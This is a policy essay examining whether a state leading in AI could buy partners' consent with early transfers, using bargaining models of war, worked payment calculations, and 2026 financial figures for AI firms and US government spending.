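# Paying partners early: transfers by an AI leader before it becomes dominant

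## What does it mean to pay partners early, and why would an AI leader do it?

Companies and governments are competing to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. A country that built such systems well before the others might become enormously rich and, on some accounts, too strong for anyone else to constrain. Other countries have reason to resist that, and some are able to. One way to win their consent is an early transfer, in which the leading country gives them something valuable while they can still obstruct its progress, instead of promising them a share of the gains later.

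Suppose a country leads in AI and wants two others to accept its lead. One is an ally whose factories make the advanced chips that the leader's AI companies depend on. The other is a rival with a serious AI programme. The leader wants the ally to keep supplying it with chips and to refuse them to the rival, and it wants the rival to stop its most advanced work. It could promise each country a tenth of all future income from AI, or it could offer a smaller sum of money, or some technology, today. Even if the tenth might turn out to be worth a hundred times more, both countries might be right to take today's offer, because neither has any way of collecting the tenth if the leader changes its mind.

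### The parties and the stakes

The leader is whichever state is ahead in AI, or a developer with a state behind it. Companies, not governments, currently build the strongest systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, argues that this matters less than it might seem, because governments can buy what companies make, and foreign governments may assume that a company has close ties to its government whether or not it does. The paper cites research showing that Chinese military analysts read Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power.

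A partner is any state whose consent or restraint the leader wants, so the rival in the example is a partner too. A partner's leverage is whatever it can do now to hurt or slow the leader: racing, sabotage, war, or withholding chips and other inputs. Several states have leverage over chips. The United States, for example, has had to coordinate its restrictions on chip technology for China with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, as Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

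Dominance is a lead so large that others can no longer resist or punish the leader. The literature mostly calls this a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get one's way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI is certain to provide it, because the leader would have to reduce the damage it expects from retaliation, including a nuclear strike, to a level it could accept. RAND researchers describe a related disagreement about economic dominance. One view is that rivals will invest, imitate and catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, and that only the speed is in doubt. The other view is that advanced AI could let a leader entrench itself permanently. A partner that merely fears dominance may use its leverage while it still has some, without waiting for this disagreement to be settled.

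A transfer is early if it reaches the partner while that leverage lasts. A later share is a part of the gains that the leader promises to pay after becoming dominant.

### Why a promise to share later is hard to believe

In many ordinary bargains, one side acts first and the other pays later. These work because a court will enforce the debt, or because the debtor wants to do business again. The leader's bargain with its rival has neither support. Today the rival can race, sabotage or threaten war, so the leader has good reason to promise it a tenth. But if the rival accepts and shuts down its advanced programme, then some years later the leader will be dominant and the rival will have no means of hitting back. The leader would then give up a great deal and gain nothing by handing over the tenth. The rival can foresee this when the offer is made, so it turns the offer down and keeps racing,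 even though both sides would have preferred the deal.

This is the commitment problem, which can arise without malice on either side. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell, whose work gives the standard example of how a large shift in power can turn bargaining into conflict even when both sides have complete information.

Concern for reputation usually gives states a reason to keep their promises, but it is a weaker reason for a state that expects to become dominant. States mostly hold each other to account through repeated dealings, and a dominant state might not care much about future ones. Voters may not punish a political leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if their country gains from it. Patell and Guest still think a ruined reputation would do the dominant state some harm, because ruling as a tyrant has drawbacks compared with simply being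 the richest country in the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states can change the incentives when a state believes its survival is at stake.

Firms face this difficulty too. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI developers would pledge to donate a large part of any extremely large future profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled the proposal and found that firms would gain from joining in a wide range of scenarios, but the pledge works only if the firms believe it.

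### Why both sides might want a deal before the winner is known

States still have a strong reason to bargain early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both could in principle sign, because a state would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Both options give the same share on average, but the gamble leaves the state with nothing four times out of five.

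Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example of how much this could matter. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) Two powers each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of becoming dominant. The one that does will hold 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. If each power values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the total would give each of them 5,000. By the same arithmetic, a 20% chance in MacAskill and Moorhouse's case is worth about 6 units, while a guaranteed fifth is worth 2,000.

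The example depends mainly on the assumption about orders of magnitude. A state that valued every extra unit equally would be indifferent between a guaranteed fifth and a one-in-five chance of everything, so this would give it no reason to bargain. The example also assumes that the two powers agree on the odds and that one of them will become dominant if they make no deal.

As the race becomes lopsided, the gains from a deal shrink. In Forethought's model, an even split appeals to both sides only while each has between roughly an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range, the favourite will accept only a larger share. A favourite can also have reasons besides risk aversion to make a deal. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still be better off joining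 a treaty, depending on how highly it values victory and how likely it thinks the race is to end in catastrophe. They add that if the favourite hesitates, the state that is behind could offer it concessions. That payment would go in the opposite direction from the one in the opening example.

None of this explains why the winner would pay. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has an incentive to share. Their agreement works because it is binding, but they leave open what would bind it. So even though uncertainty gives both sides a reason to sign, the loser has reason to doubt that the winner will pay. Forethought looks for ways to solve this problem: growing in step so that neither side can break away, AI systems that punish their own side for cheating, or a jointly built enforcer. It is "more hopeful than not", but concedes that decision-makers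 might find the best mechanisms too strange to trust.

Paying early is meant to avoid the gap instead. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a parallel argument about humans bargaining with AI systems that may outgrow them. It concludes that a binding device has its best chance of working if the parties set it up while the humans still have leverage. The parties must also bargain over the device's terms, which reflect their relative strength at the time.

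### What a leader can hand over

Dennis and colleagues divide what a leader could share into development resources, access to finished AI systems, and financial proceeds. Development resources are what a country needs to build its own AI, such as computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of how to train models. Access means using systems that someone else built, through an app, an interface that lets a customer's software query a model on the developer's machines, or a model that anyone can download. Financial proceeds are a share of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue they generate.

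In a shorter summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis compare the three kinds of transfer. Money gives the recipient the most freedom to choose, but it may do little for a country that wants to help build AI. Development resources help such a country most, but they also raise the most concern about dangerous technology spreading. Access is perhaps the easiest to arrange, provided someone guards against misuse.

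Gifts also differ in how much they change the balance of power between giver and receiver. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) uses "benefit-sharing" for gifts that leave relative power roughly unchanged, and "power-sharing" for gifts that strengthen the recipient enough to shift it. Letting a partner use an American model under monitoring is benefit-sharing. Power-sharing includes handing over the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it unsupervised) or giving a foreign government a veto over key decisions about deploying AI. Justen admits that the line is blurry, because a very large gift of money that the giver cannot take back starts to look like power-sharing.

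The ally and the rival in the opening example probably need different things. Justen suggests offering a chip supplier such as Taiwan more American protection and financial benefits. He suggests offering competitors narrow AI models that help much more with defence than attack, in return for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk work and not to steal model weights. But he doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to give up its most advanced development. China could worry that the United States would take the concession and keep the technology to itself.

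Justen also notes that gifts differ in how easily the giver can revoke them, which matters for deciding what counts as early. Cash is hard to take back, but the leader can easily cut off access to a model on its own servers. A partner that receives such access still relies on the leader's future goodwill, much as if it had accepted a promise. Dennis and colleagues similarly worry that if the leader withdraws benefits a recipient has planned around, the recipient may end up more exposed than before it had any.

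### Promising restraint instead

Patell and Guest start from the same fear of a dominant leader, but their remedy need not involve payments. They propose that the United States try to convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if its AI made that easy. The United States would do this out of self-interest, because a frightened adversary might launch a preventive war, which would be very costly even for the likely winner.

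Two obstacles recur in their paper. The first is that power shifts, so a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a state that AI has made many times richer. The second is that intentions change. Officials leave, and those who stay may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach, so evidence about today's government is a limited guide to the government that will hold the advantage.

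In their formal model, the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the adversary doesn't. The United States chooses a signal of restraint, and the adversary then decides whether to attack. If the adversary doesn't attack, the United States becomes dominant and decides whether to exploit its position. A promise with a penalty attached fully reassures the adversary in this model only if the penalty is at least as large as everything an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise. Spending money up front reassures the adversary less, because the money is gone whatever happens next and so doesn't affect what a dominant government prefers to do. An aggressive government will gladly spend it to avoid a war while it waits to become dominant.

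For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining weaker measures: sustained diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and strengthening Congress's say over the use of force. Their more ambitious options include escrow, in which the United States would place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. They find three problems with escrow. If the assets come back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then. Any amount that is politically possible now may be too small to matter later. And a dominant state might seize the assets. They offer partial answers, the most interesting of which is to keep a large stock of AI chips abroad indefinitely, where the United States could use them remotely but the host country could destroy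 them.

They accept that none of this would fully reassure an adversary convinced that America will become dominant and that it means harm. They argue for trying anyway because real adversaries are unsure on both counts. A modest increase in confidence might keep such an adversary from starting a war, and it might only need to last until the adversary catches up.

### What an early payment could accomplish

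Web and preprint searches turned up no study of early transfers by an AI leader. Forethought's essay comes nearest, but it deals with agreements made early and carried out late. The case for paying early therefore has to draw on bargaining theory, one formal model of technology sharing, and the history of nuclear exports. Even a list of what such a payment could do has to be inferred from the papers above.

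The most obvious purpose is compensation. The partner gives something up now, by shipping chips or stopping a programme, and is paid now, so it doesn't have to predict whether a dominant leader will honour an old debt. It does have to consider whether that leader would take the payment back. The shift in power helps a little here, because a sum that matters today might not be worth the trouble of seizing once the leader is vastly richer. But the same shift means that today's payment may look paltry beside what the partner is giving up, and the size of the payment needed depends on that comparison. Paying for restraint could also reward the wrong behaviour, because, as Justen warns, states that expect payment for slowing down may speed up first to have more to sell.

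An early payment might also signal good intentions, though Patell and Guest's model suggests the signal would be weak. They do not discuss payments to a rival, but such a payment fits their description of a cost the leader can't recover whatever it does later. A leader planning to exploit its dominance would be as willing to pay it as one planning to share. At most, the payment would slightly sway an adversary that was already unsure, or make a later betrayal more embarrassing.

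A payment can also change what the partner is able to do later, which doesn't depend on the partner knowing the leader's intentions. Money can do some of this if the partner spends it on its own defences or computing power, while technology does it directly. A partner with strong cyber defences is harder to coerce even if the leader turns out to be aggressive, so the payment removes some of what a dishonest leader would have gained by waiting. However, Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap and draws a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A capability that helps a partner may also spread to others whom the leader never meant to help.

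## How large would an early payment have to be?

An early payment has to be worth at least as much to the partner as the leverage the partner gives up. Political scientists who study war have a way to calculate this minimum because, like the partner, a state watching a rival grow stronger must choose between acting now and taking what the rival offers.

### Why there is usually room for a deal

War destroys things, so two states that fight end up with less to divide. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is therefore some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. To explain a war, one has to explain what stopped the states from reaching such a settlement.

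Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) illustrates the point with a dispute over territory. Suppose that state A would win a war with probability 60%, and that the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 48% of the original value to A and 32% to B. B can offer A 48% and keep 52%. B gains the full 20% that peace saves, so it would rather pay than fight, even though it concedes nearly half the value.

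Needing a large payment therefore doesn't prevent a deal by itself. Fearon gives two reasons why states fight anyway. They may hide their strength or resolve in order to bargain better, or they may face the commitment problem, which is the main difficulty for an AI leader.

### When power is about to shift

Powell's model has the two sides divide a new pie every year. Each side values next year's pie at a fraction β of this year's, so all the pies from now on are worth a total of V = 1/(1 − β), or 20 of today's pies if β is 0.95. In any year either side can fight, and the winner takes every later pie, less whatever the war destroys. M is what a side can expect to get from fighting.

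Now suppose that the leader will be much stronger next year. If the partner fights today, it can expect M(partner). If it doesn't, it can get at most the whole of this year's pie, plus whatever the leader will still concede next year. But next year the leader won't accept less than it could win by fighting at its new strength, M(leader, next year). The partner's best possible offer is therefore worth 1 + β[V − M(leader, next year)], and no offer is good enough if

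M(partner) > 1 + β[V − M(leader, next year)].

Powell rearranges this into a condition that is easier to interpret:

β·M(leader, next year) − M(leader, now) > V − [M(leader, now) + M(partner)].

The left side is how much the leader's prospects from fighting improve over the year. The right side is what both parties save by not fighting. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power is larger than the saving.

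Powell reduces the condition to a rule of thumb for sides that care about the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction d of the value and the leader's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, the partner fights when Δ(1 − d) > d. A war that destroys a tenth of everything can't deter a partner that expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 11 percentage points. If the leader is about to go from even odds to certain victory, war would have to permanently destroy at least a third of everything for the partner to prefer waiting.

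Powell has doubts about how often this happens. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), he recalls his earlier suggestion that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause wars in this way. In a survey essay, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he adds that a state can offset a shock by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence he reports comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power have been more likely to adopt rules that make their policies hard to undo. Dominance through AI would be a much larger and faster shift than ordinary growth produces, so the doubt about size matters less here, though it is still uncertain whether such a shift will happen at all.

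*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports an experiment in which people played a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage the rising side made an offer, and the declining side either accepted it or fought. Between the stages, the odds of winning a fight moved towards the rising side. People started fewer preventive wars when this shift was smaller. This supports the direction of the theory, but it is weak evidence of how governments would behave with far more at stake.

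### Leverage short of war

A partner can use its power in ways other than war. Powell found the same condition in models of coups and of political parties that constrain their successors, and in the survey essay he replaces war with an "outside option", meaning any costly step that a side can take alone to impose a division. For a partner facing an AI leader, the step might be an embargo on chips, sabotage of data centres, or a race to build the same technology. These steps differ from the war in the model in ways that change how large the early payment must be.

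In the model, a war settles matters permanently, but an embargo may only delay the leader's dominance, because the leader can build its own factories or find another supplier. Suppose a chip-making ally receives a tenth of the pie each year, and an embargo would hold off the leader's dominance for five years, counting this one, but cost the ally 2% of the pie a year. If the ally expects nothing after that, the embargo is worth about 0.36 of one year's pie to it, and the leader can match that out of this year's pie. If the ally could keep the embargo up forever, it would be worth 1.6 years' pie, which is more than the leader has to give today.

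The partner can also choose how much pressure to apply. Kenkel and Schram (2023) list options between war and peace, such as cyberattacks, drone strikes and support for an adversary's enemies, and argue that models which leave them out make systematically limited predictions. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, models a declining state that can accept its rival's rise, go to war, or slow the rise through low-level operations, which he calls "hassling". The rising state doesn't know how good its rival is at hassling, so it doesn't know how fast it can grow without provoking a response. An AI leader would be similarly unsure how much interference its payment would prevent. Even a partner with no hope of winning a war might be able to slow the leader with little effort, and it would have reason to exaggerate that ability.

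Paying a rival to stop only minor forms of pressure, such as sabotage, might backfire by making war more attractive to the rival. Liu (2021) argues in *Hassling as Money Burning* that states sometimes tolerate low-level conflict because it helps prevent a bigger one. If the harassment would continue after a war, the winner would gain less from winning, so the declining state has less reason to attack.

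### The price in years of the pie

In *War with Sovereign Debt*, Krainin, Ramsay and Wang ask whether a rising state can borrow enough to buy off a rival, which first requires working out how much the rival would demand. Their model is about ordinary states, so treating the rising state as an AI leader extends it. This section also assumes that the partner keeps its side of the deal after the leader pays.

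The model has two periods, this year and everything after it. If the two sides fight this year, the partner wins with probability p, and the winner takes every pie from then on. Each side loses κ by fighting, measured in years of the pie. After this year the leader becomes dominant, which here means it would be certain to win any war.

Fighting now gives the partner an expected p/(1 − β) − κ. If it takes a payment X instead, it will have almost no bargaining power next year. It can still extract a little, because the leader would pay up to κ to avoid a war that it was sure to win but that would still cost it something. That is worth βκ today. The partner therefore accepts if X + βκ is at least p/(1 − β) − κ, and the smallest payment that works is

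X = p/(1 − β) − (1 + β)κ.

In their illustration, Krainin and colleagues set β at 0.95 and κ at 0.5, which means that each side loses half of one year's pie in a war. The required payment, X, is then 20p − 0.975. It comes to 0.03 years of the pie for a partner with a 5% chance of winning, 1.0 years for one with a 10% chance, and 9.0 years for an equal. This agrees with their separate condition for war without borrowing, which puts the limit at p = 9.9%, where X reaches one.

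The table gives the required payment for other costs of war, and for cases in which the leader may not become dominant. Zero means the partner wouldn't fight even if it received nothing.

| Partner's chance of winning now | Dominance certain, κ = 0.5 | Dominance certain, κ = 0.1 | Dominance certain, κ = 2 | 50% chance of dominance, κ = 0.5 | 10% chance of dominance, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
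| 5% | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

Each percentage point added to the partner's chance of winning raises the required payment by a fifth of a year's pie. The leader can't pay more than this year's pie unless it borrows or finds money elsewhere. That is enough to pay off a weak partner but far too little to pay off an equal.

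X is everything the partner receives this year, including what it already gets, so a partner that now gets half of the pie would need another 8.5 years' worth rather than 9. The pie includes only what the two sides are contesting. In Krainin and colleagues' model, the loser keeps its domestic resources. If the partner expects a dominant leader to dictate trade terms and little else, the pie is small and nine years of it might be affordable. If the partner fears for its survival as a state, the pie includes everything it owns.

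**Losses from fighting.** The payment an equal partner would require falls to one year's pie only if each side would lose about 4.6 years' worth in a war. A nuclear war might well destroy more than that, so a rival that could stop the leader only by starting one has a weak case for a large payment. The partner would lose far less through sabotage, and if sabotage had the same chance of stopping the leader, the required payment would be close to the top of the table.

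The formula probably understates the price somewhat, because it assumes that a dominant leader still loses κ if it fights, and a leader that others can no longer punish would lose much less. If it loses nothing, the partner can extract nothing later and the price rises to p/(1 − β) − κ. That adds about half a year's pie to every price in the first column, raising the weakest partner's from almost nothing to 0.5 years and an equal's from 9.0 to 9.5.

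**The chance of dominance.** If the leader becomes dominant with probability ρ, the price is p[1 + βρ/(1 − β)] − (1 + β)κ. With the same β and κ, today's pie is large enough to pay off an equal if ρ is below about 16%. In this model the leader gets only one chance, and if it fails, the balance stays where it was. If the leader could try again every year, the partner would lose more and the price would be higher.

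The size of the payment also depends on what the partner believes about ρ. If the leader tells an equal partner that dominance has a 10% chance, that implies a payment of half a year's pie, but a partner that thinks the chance is 50% will ask for 4.3 years' worth. The leader's companies probably know more about their progress than the partner does, but the leader has a reason to understate it, so its assurances won't settle the disagreement. This is the other problem Fearon identified, and it can prevent a deal that the leader could afford if both sides had the same information.

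The partner might keep some power after the leader pulls ahead, and the more it keeps, the smaller the payment it needs. If the partner starts out as the leader's equal and its chance of winning drops to 20% instead of zero, it needs a payment worth 5.2 years of the pie. If its chance drops no lower than about 42%, today's pie is enough.

A slower shift also helps, because the leader can pay in instalments while the partner still has leverage to collect the next one. Suppose the leader makes the offers each year, as in the model from Powell's survey essay, and an equal partner's chance of winning falls steadily to zero. With the numbers above, each year's pie covers that year's instalment only if the decline takes about 18 years or longer. Even with an 18-year decline, the first instalment takes nearly all of the first year's pie.

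An equal partner would need an early payment worth about 4 years of the pie if the discount factor β is 0.9, and 49 years if β is 0.99. A partner government that worries mostly about the next election would therefore settle for much less than one planning for future generations.

Krainin and colleagues assume the pie stays the same size every year, but people expect advanced AI to make it much larger. If every later pie were ten times the size of today's, a partner that thought it had a 5% chance of winning those pies by fighting would cost about 8.6 of today's pies instead of 0.03. Diminishing returns reduce the payment needed. In Forethought's example, a partner with a 10% chance would accept a guaranteed 2.5 units, although it already holds 10. A partner with an even chance would want 100, five times what the two powers hold together. On these assumptions, the leader could use present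 wealth to pay off a partner with up to roughly a one-in-three chance, if the partner can be sure of keeping the money.

### More than one partner

A leader would probably have to deal with several partners. If five of them each have a 10% chance of stopping it and they act alone, the formula gives a total payment of 5.1 years' pie. If they form an alliance with a combined 50% chance, they can demand 9.0, because they share the cost of one war instead of each bearing it alone. This gives partners a reason to bargain together and the leader a reason to approach them one at a time.

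Bargaining one at a time creates another problem if the leader needs everyone's consent. Suppose that three countries each make a different part essential to every AI chip, and that the support of all three is worth 9 years' pie to the leader. If two of them sign for one year's pie each, the third can hold out for almost 7. Each country would therefore rather sign last, so perhaps none of them signs. The leader could discourage holding out by making offers that expire, or by developing a second source for each part. If the leader needed only two of the three countries, they would have to compete for its business and the price would fall.

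Paying one partner can also reduce the payment another requires. Powell points out that a third party changing sides can greatly shift the balance between the other two. He cites Fearon and Laitin's study of thirty civil wars, which associates the end of a war with changes in foreign support for one side. If winning over a chip-making ally cuts a rival's chance of stopping the leader from 30% to 20%, the payment the rival requires falls by 2 years' pie, so the leader could gain by paying the ally anything less than that. The rival can make a similar calculation and bid for the ally too.

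Searches found only one formal result on many states, by Krainin and colleagues. It builds on an earlier theorem about countries in a network, where each country can fight its neighbours and their military strength keeps fluctuating. If the countries care enough about the future, war always breaks out, whatever they pay or lend one another, and it recurs until only one of them is still armed. This happens because sooner or later some country can expect to get more from fighting than from an equal share of everything, and no earlier promise can stop it. An AI lead would be a single large jump in strength instead of constant fluctuation, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But it suggests that payments within a group of potential enemies can't be relied on to keep the peace indefinitely.

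Payments also give states a reason to acquire leverage. In the first column of the table, a state that raises its chance of stopping the leader from 5% to 10% raises its price by a full year's pie. It would gain by spending anything less than that on a sabotage unit or a crash AI programme, as long as it expected the leader to pay for the result. This is a rough estimate of the incentive behind Justen's worry that states will speed up to have more to sell. The leader could base its offers on each partner's position at a fixed past date, but a partner that has since become more dangerous would have no reason to accept the old price.

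Even a first payment to one partner can encourage others to make demands. Fearon observes that a leader may fight a destructive war rather than make a concession in one dispute, if the concession would lead other states to conclude that it is very reluctant to use force. He notes that people sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. An AI leader that paid one rival generously would show every other state how much it wanted to avoid a confrontation.

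### What a payment reveals about the leader

So far the partner has assumed the worst, that a dominant leader will give up only what the partner can extract. A leader that meant to share could pay much less if it could prove that intention, so it would like the payment to serve as proof.

Fearon writes that a signal is informative about a state's resolve only if it is costly in a way that might make a less resolved state unwilling to send it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) applies similar reasoning to trust. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predictions.

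An AI leader, by contrast, is probably willing to pay more if it plans to take everything later than if it plans to share. Suppose the partner is its equal and the numbers are the same as before, so that a war now is worth 9.5 years' pie to each side. Suppose also that the leader will become dominant if the partner consents, and that the two split this year's pie evenly. A leader that shares every later pie equally ends up with 10 years' pie, so the partner's consent is worth only 0.5 to it. A leader that takes every later pie ends up with 19.5, so consent is worth 10.

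Write G(share) and G(exploit) for these two gains. A payment m tells the two leaders apart if the sharing leader would make it and the exploiting leader wouldn't, which requires

G(exploit) < m ≤ G(share).

No payment can satisfy this when G(exploit) is 10 and G(share) is 0.5. Both kinds of leader would pay anything up to half a year's pie, which is all the leader has this year after the even split. If the leader had more to offer, only the exploiting kind would pay it, so a very generous offer could be a bad sign. This fits with Patell and Guest's finding that money spent up front does very little to reassure an adversary.

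The result holds under some changes to the assumptions. If both leaders also fear a catastrophic race, consent becomes more valuable to each by the same amount, so the gap between them remains. The sharing leader could treat the payment as an advance on what it means to give later, so that paying costs it little, but the exploiting leader would still match any advance of less than 10. The result does change if the sharing leader cares enough about the partner's welfare for its own sake. It would outbid the exploiter if it valued a dollar in the partner's hands at more than about 90 cents in its own, though few governments value a rival's welfare that highly.

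A transfer that makes exploitation harder works differently, because it costs the exploiting leader something that the sharing leader never planned to take. Let c be the cost of the transfer to either leader, and h the amount by which it reduces the gains from exploitation. The transfer separates the two if

c ≤ G(share) and c + h > G(exploit).

Suppose the leader gives the partner defensive technology at a cost of 0.3 years' pie, which leaves the partner with some chance of winning a later war and therefore a claim to a matching share of later pies. An exploiting leader loses 0.19 years' pie for every percentage point of that chance. To drive the exploiter out completely, h would have to be more than 9.7 and the partner would need to keep a 51% chance of winning, so the transfer would have to prevent the leader from becoming dominant at all.

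Smaller transfers of technology are still more useful than money. If the partner keeps a 20% chance, a leader determined to exploit it will still make the transfer and take the rest, but the partner is left with later pies worth 3.8 years' pie, far more than the half-year's pie the leader could have paid in cash. Some leaders would be only mildly tempted to exploit the partner. A government that expected trouble at home for breaking its word might value the partner's consent at 3 years' pie, instead of 10, if it planned to exploit the partner. A cash payment of 0.3 years' pie wouldn't change its plans, but transferring the technology would lose it more than it hoped to gain, so it would do better by sharing.

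The weak point of such a transfer is its cost, c, which includes any harm from a partner turning the technology against the leader or letting it leak to others. In this example, even a well-meaning leader will refuse once c exceeds half a year's pie.

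## How much wealth could an AI leader hand over today?

An early transfer has to come from what the leader earns or owns before AI makes it very rich. The United States is the obvious case to measure, because the companies with the largest AI revenues are American. The companies that build the models spend more than they earn, and most of the companies that build the data centres are now in a similar position.

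### What AI companies earn and what they have left

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes this from the prospectus for the company's first public sale of shares. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. These are the company's own figures, and US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of the latest quarter. In 2025, the last full year, Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

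At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But it has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

OpenAI hasn't published accounts, so its figures come from investor documents and unnamed sources. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, cites documents viewed by The Wall Street Journal that put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and the operating loss at $10.9 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and will spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in. OpenAI reportedly expects its revenue to triple in 2027 and to burn another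 $40 billion that year. If that forecast is right, OpenAI will have no surplus cash to give away even with $105 billion in revenue.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't directly comparable either. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. In September, several outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $70 billion, a figure that came from an attempt to restate its revenue by Anthropic's method. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrects this to $50 billion.

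NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used for AI, is the exception to all this spending. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, figures that are also not yet audited. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, or about $112 billion at an annual rate. This annual rate is probably the best measure of how much the AI industry could give away without cutting its own plans.

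Adding up all these revenues would overstate the pool. When a bank pays Anthropic for Claude, some of the money goes to the cloud company that runs it, and some of that goes to the chip designer that supplied the cloud company, so the same dollar can appear in three sets of accounts.

### What a payment would take away from the lead

The cloud companies have much less spare cash than they used to. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the guidance that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave investors in October, and gets $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026. Some of this has little to do with AI, since about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went outside its cloud business. Over the past twelve months, the four companies together had $62.4 billion left after capital spending, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta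 each spent more than they took in. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) gives a slightly higher total for the year and reports that the companies are issuing unprecedented amounts of debt to pay for it.

Any payment that comes out of these budgets reduces the computing power that creates the lead. The four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. At that rate of growth, a company that gave away a tenth of its budget every year would stay about nine weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, and one that gave away half would stay about 14 months behind. A nine-week delay might be tolerable for a leader that is a year ahead, but it would use up most of a three-month lead.

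The same sum can be worth more to a partner if it comes out of the leader's data-centre budget rather than money for roads or pensions, provided the partner can check that it did. Cutting the data-centre budget delays the leader's AI progress, and the partner may value that delay because it postpones the moment when the partner loses its leverage.

### What a government could add

The American government has much more money than the AI companies, though most of it is already committed. US output is roughly $31 trillion a year. In the 2025 fiscal year the federal government collected about $5.2 trillion and spent about $7 trillion, so it would have to pay for a transfer with new taxes, cuts elsewhere or more borrowing. In 2024 it gave about $63 billion in official development aid, or 0.2% of national income, and in 2025 it shut down its main aid agency.

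A government also has to tax a company's profits before it can hand them over. At the standard 21% federal rate, a tax on all of NVIDIA's operating income would raise about $65 billion a year, roughly enough to pay for the 2024 aid budget.

Some governments have handed over much more. The United States sent western Europe about $13 billion in total under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1951, or about 1.1% of American output each year. The same share today would be $340 billion a year. After France lost the war of 1870–71, the peace treaty required it to pay Germany 5 billion francs. France transferred about 22% of one year's output in a little over two years, raising most of the money by selling bonds.

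| Amount | Dollars | Share of US GDP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue, 2026 | $35 billion | 0.1% | Unnamed sources |
| US development aid, 2024 | $63 billion | 0.2% | Official statistics |
| Anthropic revenue, latest quarter × 4 | $68 billion | 0.2% | Company-stated, unaudited |
| NVIDIA net income, latest quarter × 4 | $261 billion | 0.8% | Company-stated, unaudited |
| A transfer on the scale of the Marshall Plan | $340 billion a year | 1.1% | Historical share applied to today |
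| Capital spending of four technology firms, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.4% | Company guidance |
| A transfer on the scale of the French indemnity | $6.8 trillion in total | 22% | Historical share applied to today |

France's payments to Germany show that a rich state can send a fifth of a year's output abroad in a short time without collapsing. They are a poor guide to what a leader would volunteer, because German troops occupied part of France until it had paid. The Marshall Plan is closer to an early transfer, since the United States was by far the stronger party and paid partly to keep western Europe out of the Soviet bloc.

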